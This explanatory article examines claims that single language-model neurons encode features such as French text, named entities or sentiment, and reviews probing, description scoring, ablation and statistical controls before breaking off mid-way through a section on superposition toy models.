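# Single neurons for negation, entities, syntax and sentiment in language models, and how well the claims hold up

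## Neurons, features and what specialisation means

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To do this, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent, and the simplest hope is that a single number represents one recognisable thing. Since 2015, researchers have reported such numbers for the sentiment of a review, the grammatical number of a subject, negation, and named people and places. They usually call them neurons, by loose analogy with brain cells.

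In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe a typical case, a neuron that activates almost only on French text. They found it in Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report a neuron for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The weakest reading of "This is the French neuron" is that the neuron's activation tends to be higher when the text is French. The strongest is that the model stores the information that it is reading French only in that activation. Deciding which reading an experiment supports requires first establishing what kind of number a neuron is and what counts as one thing for it to represent.

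### Three kinds of unit

"Unit" is the neutral word for any single number inside a network. Researchers use "neuron" for three kinds of unit that work quite differently.

The LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a common design for language models before the transformer, reads a text one token at a time and carries a set of memory values forward. Each value sits in a cell controlled by three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every token. The forget gate multiplies the old memory value, so a 1 keeps it and a 0 erases it. The input gate sets how much new material enters the cell, and the output gate sets how much of the cell's content the rest of the network receives. A cell whose forget gate stays near 1 can hold a value across many words, and a network needs this to keep track of a plural subject until it reaches the verb. A study of "units" in an LSTM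 may mean either the stored value or the gated output, which can differ because a closed output gate blocks a value that the cell still holds.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, keep a running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. Attention layers move information between positions; feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, work on each position separately. An MLP layer is a bank of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has coordinates, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Neuron $i$ has an input vector $\mathbf{w}^{\text{in}}_i$, an output vector $\mathbf{w}^{\text{out}}_i$ and a constant $b_i$. Its activation is

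$$a_i = f(\mathbf{w}^{\text{in}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual vector after normalisation and $f$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The dot product measures how far $\mathbf{x}$ points along the input vector. The neuron then adds $a_i \mathbf{w}^{\text{out}}_i$ to the residual stream, and the layer's whole contribution is the sum of these terms plus a constant vector. The output vector is the same for every text, and only the amount $a_i$ varies. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compare the arrangement to a lookup table: the input vector is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and the output vector is the value that the match retrieves.

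Many current open models use a gated variant. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models built with one called SwiGLU, and traces the idea of gating back to the LSTM. A gated neuron, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out, has two vectors on the input side:

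$$a = \text{Swish}(\mathbf{w}^{\text{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x}) \times (\mathbf{w}^{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{x}).$$

Swish passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. The first factor therefore behaves roughly like a switch, while the second supplies an amount and a sign. This means a gated neuron that "fires" for something can have a strongly negative activation, in which case it subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. Researchers who collect only the texts with the highest activations miss these negative cases.

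Other studies look at a coordinate of the residual stream, such as the 300th number in the running vector. Every layer can read and add to this coordinate, and it has no input or output vector of its own.

### Features, and neurons with one or several

The field has no settled definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". It could be any property that people understand, but that excludes properties a model has discovered and people have not. Or it could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards this last definition and concede that it is slightly circular. The circularity is a serious drawback for judging claims about neurons, because the definition assumes that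 features get dedicated neurons in a large enough network. Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognise, which is more useful when the claim concerns French or Obama. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, instead call such a property a "concept" and keep "feature" for the model's internal activations.

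A monosemantic neuron responds to exactly one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. The distinction depends on how narrowly one defines a feature. Geva and colleagues drew 160 neurons at random from a 16-layer transformer and had graduate students in language processing read the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron responded to military passages that ended in "base" or "bases". This could count as one feature (military bases) or two (a military topic and a particular word). In clear cases of polysemanticity, a neuron responds to things with no such connection. The leading explanation for these cases is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

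### Why an MLP neuron has a better claim than a residual coordinate

The same vector can be described in many coordinate systems, so the direction that represents French might lie along a single axis or diagonally across all of them. If nothing in the architecture distinguishes the axes from other directions, there is no reason to expect features to lie along them. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when something in the architecture does distinguish its axes, and they generally reserve the word "neuron" for those axes.

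The residual stream fails this test, at least on paper. Suppose someone applies one rotation $R$ to every residual vector and turns all the weights that read from the stream or write to it to match. Rotations preserve dot products, so

$$(R\mathbf{w}) \cdot (R\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}.$$

After the change of coordinates, each neuron computes the same activation as before, and the model makes the same predictions. But coordinate 300 is now a mixture of all the old coordinates, so any meaning it seemed to have came from the arbitrary choice of coordinates.

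Inside an MLP layer, rotating the values before the nonlinearity and rotating them back afterwards can change the result, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, two ReLU neurons that receive the values $(1, -1)$ output $(1, 0)$. If the values are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead. The computation depends on these particular axes, so there is a reason for features to line up with them during training. The same is true of LSTM cells, because each gate multiplies its own cell's value. This makes it sensible to ask what a single neuron means, but it doesn't guarantee that features line up with neurons.

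The coordinates of real residual streams are less arbitrary than the rotation argument implies. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of its 1,280 residual coordinates took on extreme values. These extremes disappeared when they rotated the stream at random, so they were tied to the original axes. After ruling out layer normalisation and rounding error, they concluded that the most likely cause was Adam, the training algorithm. Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, so its updates depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, imagine rotating a network's parameters, training it, and then undoing the rotation. Plain stochastic gradient descent would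 yield the same model as training without the rotation, while Adam would yield a different one.

However, an oversized coordinate need not mean anything a person would recognise. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested for meaning directly in 12 models. For each of a set of linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is well formed or how pleasant a word is, they picked the residual coordinate that correlated best with the property and measured the correlation on new examples. They then repeated the procedure after random rotations. Correlations were higher on the original axes by 0.018 to 0.054, depending on the kind of property. This advantage is small, and a rotation optimised for the purpose did much better than the original axes. The advantage also grew during training, as one would expect if training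 is its main source.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports privileged axes in the attention and MLP branches of transformers but none in the residual stream. This conflicts less with the result from de Varda and colleagues than it seems to, because the effect they measured is slight and easy to miss. A claim about a residual coordinate could therefore be true, but it has less initial support than the same claim about an MLP neuron. Even a privileged axis can be polysemantic. As de Varda and colleagues point out, showing that an axis beats a random direction is a much weaker result than showing that it encodes one feature.

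### Local and distributed coding

Neuroscientists have also argued for decades over whether a single cell represents a single thing (the local view) or a pattern of activity across a population does, with each cell taking part in many patterns (the distributed view). The extreme of the local view is the "grandmother cell", which would fire for one's grandmother and nobody else. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the name to a joke Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture at MIT, about an imaginary neurosurgeon who removed the brain cells that held a patient's memory of his mother and then moved on to grandmothers. At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed "gnostic units" for complex objects such as faces.

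Later evidence came from people with epilepsy. To find where seizures begin, surgeons implant electrodes with fine wires at the tips, which can record individual cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region essential to memory. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, review the "concept cells" that these recordings revealed. The best known responded to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and cells of this kind can also respond to a person's written and spoken name. Concept cells are not grandmother cells, because one cell can respond to more than one person. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston cell also fired for her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow. Barwich takes such findings as support for sparse coding, a middle position in which a small group of cells represents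 each thing and each cell helps represent more than one. Some recent work disputes the conceptual interpretation and attributes part of the responses to visual similarity between the pictures. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that this work used one trial per picture and a weak threshold for counting a response.

Gurnee and colleagues relate features in language models to three kinds of neural coding. A monosemantic neuron is local coding, superposition resembles sparse coding, and a feature that takes a whole layer to express resembles population coding.

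### Four claims about a neuron

A report that a unit specialises in a feature may assert any of four things, here in rising order of strength.

1. Correlation: the unit's activation changes when the feature is present.
2. Selectivity: the unit responds to the feature and to nothing else.
3. Use: the model relies on the unit for behaviour that depends on the feature.
4. Exclusivity: the unit is the only place where the model holds the feature.

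Claims about a neuron's selectivity and claims about its effect on the model's output need separate evidence. A perfectly selective neuron can make no difference to the output, and a polysemantic neuron can be vital to how the model processes French while also firing for many other things.

It is easy to find a neuron that correlates with a given label when a model has tens of thousands of neurons to search. The correlation can also overstate how specialised the neuron is. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that picked out the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of classification accuracy, but paper titles made up less than half of everything that activated it. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score much.

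Selectivity is hard to establish because it requires showing that a neuron doesn't respond to anything else. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and researchers have to decide whether that is an exception or part of what "French" means. Very rare triggers may never turn up in a random sample, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that proving a neuron monosemantic is extremely difficult. The problem is worse in neuroscience. The patient with the Aniston cell saw only about 100 images, and *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) cites an estimate that 50 to 150 others would also have activated the cell. With language models, researchers can keep testing more inputs. The entity neurons that Yona and colleagues list include one that ranked first for both Japan and the Empire of Japan, and another shared by Madrid and the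 football club Atlético de Madrid.

To show that a network uses a neuron, researchers have to intervene on it. The usual method is ablation, replacing a unit's activation with zero or some other fixed value and measuring what gets worse. Gurnee and colleagues set a single French neuron to zero in the smallest Pythia model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and the model's prediction error on French text rose by 8%. In a model with about 524,000 neurons, the same operation on one neuron raised the error by 0.2%. Selectivity is a poor guide to the effect of ablation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite evidence that a celebrated sentiment neuron has minimal impact on its network's ability to detect sentiment. They add that ablation cannot reveal whether a network needed such a unit in the first place, because it removes the unit from a network that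 learned to work with it. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), they approached that question by penalising selectivity during training.

An MLP neuron is almost never the only place where a model carries a piece of information, though headlines about a "French neuron" or an "Obama neuron" tend to suggest this kind of exclusivity. The neuron computes its activation from the residual stream, so whatever it signals was already recoverable from there. A more reasonable version of the claim is that no other unit passes the information on in a form that later layers use. Even a large ablation effect does not establish this, because other units may be necessary too. A small effect may mean that other units carry the same information or only that this one contributes little. Yona and colleagues have some of the strongest evidence that a language model uses particular neurons, but they do not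 claim exclusivity. They describe their neurons as access points to facts about an entity, "not necessarily as the only mechanism".

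## How a neuron's meaning is tested

Reading the examples that most activate a neuron, training a sparse probe and scoring a written description all rely on recorded activations, so they can only support claims about what the neuron's activity correlates with and how selective it is. Ablating a neuron or setting its activation to a chosen value changes what the model computes, so these tests can also support claims about whether the model uses the neuron.

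### The texts that activate a neuron most

The easiest test is to run a large corpus through the model and look for what the passages that activate the neuron most have in common. The result is a guess based on perhaps 20 passages out of millions, and it ignores weaker activations, which may have other causes. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who read only those 20 examples would have concluded that the neuron detects one German spelling.

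A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Their units were coordinates of BERT's final vector for the marker at the start of the input, so they are closer to residual coordinates than to MLP neurons. Unit 221 appeared to have three different meanings, depending on which corpus supplied the sentences that activated it most. Random directions in the same space were just as misleading, so a clear theme among the top examples is not evidence that a unit's axis is special. They attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vector space. If similar sentences lie close together, the few sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble each other. The other cause is that each corpus covers only a narrow slice of possible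 English sentences.

Asking other people to check the guess against the same passages helps little. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that fires on pictures of dogs and cats but not on bears or monkeys. The description "animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, so raters who see only those pictures will give it a perfect score. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most crowdsourced evaluations of neuron descriptions show raters only inputs that activate the neuron.

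### Sparse probes and rare features

A sparse probe starts from the feature instead of the neuron. Researchers label tokens or passages by whether the feature is present, record the neurons' activations, and train a linear classifier that may use at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, this means finding the single neuron that best separates the two groups. The number of possible subsets grows rapidly with $k$, so Gurnee and colleagues first keep only the neurons whose average activation differs most between the groups. They then solve the selection problem exactly for small $k$, or for larger $k$ retrain the probe repeatedly and drop the least useful neurons each time.

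They score the probe on examples it has not seen. For a single neuron, with "fires" meaning that its activation exceeds the probe's threshold, the usual measures are:

- Precision $P$: of the tokens on which the neuron fires, the share that have the feature.
- Recall $R$: of the tokens that have the feature, the share on which the neuron fires.
- F1: the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high.

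High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron is polysemantic or represents something broader than the label, while high precision with low recall suggests that it represents something narrower. But precision also depends on how common the feature is in the test set, and researchers decide how common that is. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of the tokens with a feature and on 1% of all others. The table shows the results for a million tokens if half of them have the feature, and if only 1 in 1,000 does.

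| | Balanced test set | Feature on 1 token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with the feature | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct firings | 475,000 | 950 |
| Tokens without the feature | 500,000 | 999,000 |
| False firings | 5,000 | 9,990 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 99% | 9% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.16 |

Both columns describe the same neuron, but in ordinary text more than nine in ten of its activations are on tokens without the feature. To reach 90% precision there, it could fire on at most about 1 in 9,500 of those tokens.

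Gurnee and colleagues got an F1 above 0.95 for a neuron for titles of scientific papers by comparing title tokens with a random sample of other tokens. But section headings caused over half of the neuron's activations, so its precision across all tokens was below one half, which limits F1 to 0.67 even with perfect recall. Plots that scaled each group to the same total also hid the headings, which showed up only in the raw counts.

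Better negative examples would have exposed the headings earlier. Random tokens are weak negatives because they differ from examples of the feature in many ways. A probe for politicians' names trained against random words may find a neuron for people in general. If the negatives are all names of other people, the probe may find a neuron that fires on any political content. Researchers need both kinds of negatives, and they need to think of the alternative explanations before choosing them.

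Probes with several neurons raise another ambiguity. If one neuron predicts "athlete" poorly and five predict it well, the feature may be in superposition across the five, or there may be a separate neuron for each sport. Checking whether the neurons fire together can distinguish these cases. This check helps less when a feature combines others, such as "living female footballer", which a model could represent with one neuron each for "living", "female" and "football". A sparse probe can also miss neurons, because adding one that carries the same information as a neuron already selected wouldn't improve its predictions.

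### Descriptions written by a language model

Probing requires someone to name the feature first. The best-known attempt to avoid this is OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which covers all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short description of it. Given only this description and new passages, GPT-4 then estimates the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the estimated and real activations. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* explains that a score based on ablation would have taken too much compute, and that the OpenAI team found correlation a reasonable substitute.

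Over 1,000 neurons, well under 1% of the total, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly and that most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting. It also warned that the descriptions are correlational and could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 neurons from the group that scored at least 0.8 and tested whether each fired on everything that fitted its description and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. The team also searched a large corpus for whatever activated each neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the description. The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of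 what activated them fitted. Mean F1 was 0.56. Huang and colleagues call the 64% precision and the 50% recall, the reverse of the usage above, because they treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, failed to fire on "Thursday" in one sentence and fired in another sentence about Philadelphia.

The descriptions did contain some information, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of zero. The test is harsh in counting any activation above zero as firing. Even so, neurons chosen as the best-described in the whole model should have scored higher.

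The sampling behind the original scores explains much of the gap. Each score used ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half the cases it covers. To reveal this, one of the five random passages would have to contain "2001". If a proportion $p$ of passages do, the chance is

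$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p,$$

or about 0.05% if one passage in 10,000 mentions that year. The error will almost never affect the score. This is the same difficulty as with the section headings: random samples rarely contain the cases that would prove a description wrong.

### What newer work has changed

Oikarinen and colleagues used this difficulty to design a test for any scoring method. They start with correct labels for what a unit responds to, then either delete half of the positive labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow, or add as many false positive labels as there are true ones, to imitate one that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases. Of the 18 scores they tried on vision and language models, only five passed: F1, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which measures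 overlap.

Most of the failures come from rare features. If a neuron fires on 1 token in 1,000 and a description covers that token plus one wrong one, the description's accuracy is still 99.9%, but its F1 drops from 1 to 0.67. Ordinary correlation passes the tests when researchers sample passages uniformly. When they mix the passages that activate a neuron most with random ones, as OpenAI did, correlation fails to detect overly broad descriptions in about 40% of cases. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the scores on units whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. On a scale where 1 means that every correct description outscores every incorrect one, correlation averaged 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with mixed sampling.

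A popular alternative is to have a language model write the test sentences, which solves the problem of finding rare cases. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) prompts a model for literal examples of the description and for unrelated sentences. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, tests with generated inputs favour descriptions that are too narrow. If the description is "black cat" and the neuron fires on all cats, the generator writes about black cats and unrelated things, but never about a white cat. The 2026 paper partly compensates for this with a second test, in which a judge model is given a sentence that strongly activated some component and must pick the right description from five. Because this test starts from real activations, it can reveal triggers that the description leaves out. However, the four wrong answers are unrelated, so a vague description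 could still be chosen.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested how high a rule could score without using the neuron's description. The data files for OpenAI's neurons list the five most activating passages first, so the rule predicted 1 for every token in those passages and 0 for every other token. Across 400 neurons, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's estimates from the descriptions. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it couldn't use the same shortcut. Still, a score of 0.160 is little evidence that a description captures a neuron's meaning if a rule that ignores the meaning can score higher.

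Newer scoring methods have similar problems. In "fuzzing", a language model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. On stored tests of features from a sparse autoencoder, Chen found that a rule that only counted the marks reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. The rule did need to know how many marks the negative examples had. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that the number of marks was no longer a clue, the accuracy of one of the language models hardly changed, so that model had probably not been using it. Chen also did not find that published rankings of features were wrong. The results are mainly a reason not to treat a high score as meaningful by itself. An easy remedy is to score each neuron again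 with another neuron's description. When Chen did this for the same 400 neurons, using a different scoring model, that model's average correlation fell from 0.197 to 0.017, which shows that the real descriptions had contributed something.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve descriptions by allowing a neuron more than one. The system drafts a broad account, splits it into separate conditions, groups these into clusters, and revises each cluster's description using feedback from real activations. Revision raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, to between 0.39 and 0.66. The system found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These counts depend on the clustering method and on the highly activating passages the system starts from, so they don't establish that Llama's neurons are twice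 as polysemantic.

Language models can now also run the experiments. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that forms and tests hypotheses about parts of a model. It mostly studied attention heads, but the problems with checking its conclusions apply to neurons too. The conclusions often matched those of published studies, but Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the studies and could guess the answers to others from superficial cues. Published answers can also be wrong. One attention head was labelled a "previous-token head", but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

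### Ablation

Researchers ablate a neuron in several ways, which differ in how much of its contribution $a\,\mathbf{w}^{\text{out}}$ they remove. Suppose $a = 4$ on some token and the neuron's average over a corpus is 1.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which takes away $4\,\mathbf{w}^{\text{out}}$. It measures what happens if the neuron contributes nothing.
- Mean ablation sets it to 1, which takes away $3\,\mathbf{w}^{\text{out}}$. It measures what happens if the neuron's contribution no longer depends on the input.
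- Negative ablation with a factor of −1 sets it to −4, which takes away $8\,\mathbf{w}^{\text{out}}$. It measures what happens if the neuron pushes just as hard in the opposite direction.

The choice of ablation method can change the conclusion. Suppose a unit stays close to 5 whatever the text. It carries almost no information, but later layers depend on that constant, so zero ablation may do a lot of damage, while mean ablation would do almost none. Mean ablation can also miss a real effect if researchers compute the average on the wrong text. For example, a French neuron's average over a mostly English corpus is close to its "off" value, so substituting it in a French passage removes the signal. The neuron's average over French passages is close to its "on" value, so substituting that leaves the signal in place.

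Negative ablation is the strongest of the three interventions and the hardest to interpret. A ReLU neuron never has a negative activation, so the intervention puts the model in a state that no text could produce. If a behaviour disappears, this shows that reversing the neuron's output vector can suppress it, but not that the model normally needs the neuron. Yona and colleagues use negative ablation on their entity neurons, so this limit applies to some of their evidence.

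A small effect can be as misleading as a large one, because other parts of the network may compensate. For example, neuron A might signal a plural subject, and neuron B, in a later layer, might write the same signal only when it is missing from the residual stream. When researchers ablate A, B activates and the model still produces a plural verb. Ablating B alone has no effect either, because A still provides the signal. Researchers have to ablate both to see that the model depends on the signal. The results would be the same if both neurons were active all along and either one were enough.

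Researchers can look for backup of this kind by ablating suspected partners together. They can also ablate the neuron while holding every later component at its value from the unablated run, so that nothing downstream changes in response. This second method isolates the neuron's direct effect on the output but leaves out whatever the neuron normally does through later layers.

### Setting the activation by hand

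Ablation tests whether a neuron is necessary for a behaviour. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers set the neuron to a value that should produce the behaviour, for example by switching on a French neuron in English text. This test is potentially the most convincing because its prediction can be precise. However, it requires a hypothesis about what the neuron does, and a description of the neuron's inputs doesn't provide one. OpenAI notes that a neuron that fires on full stops might mark the next word as needing a capital letter, or might track the number of sentences.

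Researchers can get a quick indication of a neuron's meaning by multiplying its output vector by the model's unembedding matrix, which converts the final residual vector into a score for each possible next token. Using this method, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence raised the scores of most capitalised tokens and lowered those of most lower-case ones. The calculation leaves out any effect the neuron has through later layers.

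The main risk in setting a neuron's activation is choosing too large a value. A large enough change along almost any direction alters what a model writes, so the result may reflect the size of the change and not the neuron's role. An interchange intervention avoids this by copying in the activation that the same neuron had on another input. For example, Huang and colleagues used the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001.

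They ran such experiments for descriptions about numbers, verbs, times and places, which covered about 80,000 of OpenAI's neurons. For each concept they ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's description scored and intervened on the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. On most tasks this worked no better than picking neurons at random, and far less well than picking neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant tokens. Only the descriptions about numbers beat random choice. Intervening on all the MLP neurons in the first layer had a strong effect, and about 80% of it came from the best-correlated fifth of them. Changing a single neuron was not enough in any task. Failure on a particular task is weaker evidence than success would be, since a neuron may matter for something that nobody tried, but the descriptions were not a useful guide to which neurons the model used.

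### Controls for causal tests

Even a large effect needs a comparison. The basic one is to intervene on an equal number of random neurons, as Huang and colleagues did. This is a weak test, because most neurons are close to zero on most texts, and ablating them there changes little. A better comparison is a neuron that is just as active on the same text but responds to something else. Researchers can also test the same neuron on different text. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the French neuron and others like it, predictions hardly changed on text outside each neuron's context.

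Matched damage controls for general harm to the model. Removing a large vector from the residual stream harms many abilities, and a delicate one like subject-verb agreement may fail only because the whole model is working badly. Ablating the comparison neuron should therefore remove a vector of similar length, which means matching both the change in activation and the length of $\mathbf{w}^{\text{out}}$. Alternatively, researchers can choose a comparison ablation that raises prediction error on general text by the same amount. If ablating the supposed agreement neuron harms agreement much more than the comparison ablation does, general damage does not explain the difference.

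The number of neurons searched also matters, for correlations as well as for interventions. Suppose a researcher correlates all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL with a label on 200 sentences, and none of the neurons is related to the label. Each correlation will still typically differ from zero by about $1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.07$ by chance. If the neurons are independent, the largest correlation will be around 0.3. About 15,000 neurons will be "significant" at the conventional 5% level. The simplest correction divides that level by the number of neurons, which gives a threshold of about $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$. This is stricter than necessary because neurons are correlated with one another. A more accurate method is to shuffle the labels and repeat the entire search many times, recording the strongest correlation each time, to measure how strong the best result can be by chance.

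Held-out data guard against chance findings more directly. If researchers pick the neuron on one set of sentences and test it on another, a score that was high by chance will fall back towards zero. Interventions need the same check, so someone who ablates thousands of neurons and reports the one with the largest effect has to measure that effect again on new text. But held-out data don't help with a flaw that both sets share. The neuron for paper titles would have passed the test on any number of new samples drawn in the same way, because section headings would have been rare in all of them.

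### A checklist

For any report that a neuron stands for a feature:

1. What kind of unit is it, and how many did the researchers search?
2. Did they measure its performance on data that played no part in choosing it?
3. What is its precision in ordinary text, with the feature as rare as it normally is?
4. Did they test close alternatives to the feature, other kinds of text, and weak activations as well as strong ones?
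5. If the evidence is a score for a description, what does the description of some other neuron score on the same examples?
6. Which value replaced the activation, and can the neuron take that value on real text?
7. How large is the effect next to that of an equally active neuron, or of an ablation that does as much general damage?
8. If the effect is small, did they check for backup?

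## Why most neurons respond to many things, and the exceptions

Most neurons that researchers examine with these methods respond to several unrelated things. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give the standard explanation that a model has too few neurons to dedicate one to each feature. Superposition is a way of fitting in the extra features. It is easiest to follow in a network small enough to work through by hand, and Elhage and colleagues built several such networks.

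### Five features in two dimensions

The input to the simplest of these networks is a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$, one for each feature. A number is 0 when its feature is absent and somewhere between 0 and 1 when it is present. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into a shorter hidden vector $W\mathbf{x}$, and the network then tries to reconstruct the original list:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}).$$

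Column $\mathbf{w}_i$ of $W$ is the direction in the hidden space that represents feature $i$. If only feature $i$ is present, at full strength, the output for another feature $j$ is $\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{w}_i$ before the bias and ReLU. This value should be zero, which requires the two directions to be perpendicular, and any nonzero value is called interference.

Two dimensions can contain only two perpendicular directions. But when Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features, each absent from 90% of inputs, it represented all five, with directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon. The table gives the numbers for vectors of length 1, with feature A along the first axis.

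| Feature | Angle | Value on first axis | Value on second axis | Output when only A is present | Same output with a bias of −0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| B | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0 |
| C | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | 0 |

Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so A adds 0.31 to B and E. A's overlap with C and D is −0.81, but this has no effect on the output because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A bias of −0.31 cancels the 0.31 in B and E.

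The bias also lowers A's own output to 0.69. Trained networks compensate by lengthening the vectors. If every vector has squared length $s$, A comes out at 1 and its neighbours at 0 when

$$s + b = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.31\,s + b = 0,$$

which gives $s \approx 1.45$ and $b \approx -0.45$. This correction is exact only for a feature at full strength. At half strength A would come out at 0.28, and below a strength of about 0.31 it would disappear.

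Someone studying this network one axis at a time, as one would study neurons, would find that the first axis responds to all five features and the second to four. Rotating the pentagon can't reduce either number below four, because an axis gives zero only for a feature perpendicular to it, and at most one of the five can be. Both axes are therefore polysemantic, although each feature has a definite direction. Someone who looked only at the first axis's strongest activations could wrongly conclude that it responds only to A, because A produces a value of 1 and the next highest is 0.31, so the top examples would all contain A.

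The arrangement can fail when two features are present at once. For example, the vectors for A and C add up to a vector that points towards B. With unit vectors and a bias of −0.31, the network outputs 0.31 for B, which is absent, and zero for A and C, which are present. How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, about 10% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present in half of the inputs, the figure is 84%.

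Superposition also creates connections between unrelated features in the weights. In the pentagon network, for example, the connection between A and B is 0.31. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard this interference as a central obstacle to explaining a whole model instead of its behaviour on one example.

### Which features get a dimension to themselves

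The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Say the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$, meaning that training multiplies errors on them by those amounts, and each is present with probability $p$. The network can keep the first feature and drop the second, do the reverse, or put the two at opposite ends of the single axis, so that a positive value means the first and a negative value the second. With the bias left out, and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected errors are:

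| Arrangement | Expected error |
|---|---|
| Keep only the first feature | $pI/3$ |
| Keep only the second feature | $p/3$ |
| Share the dimension | $p^2(1+I)/6$ |

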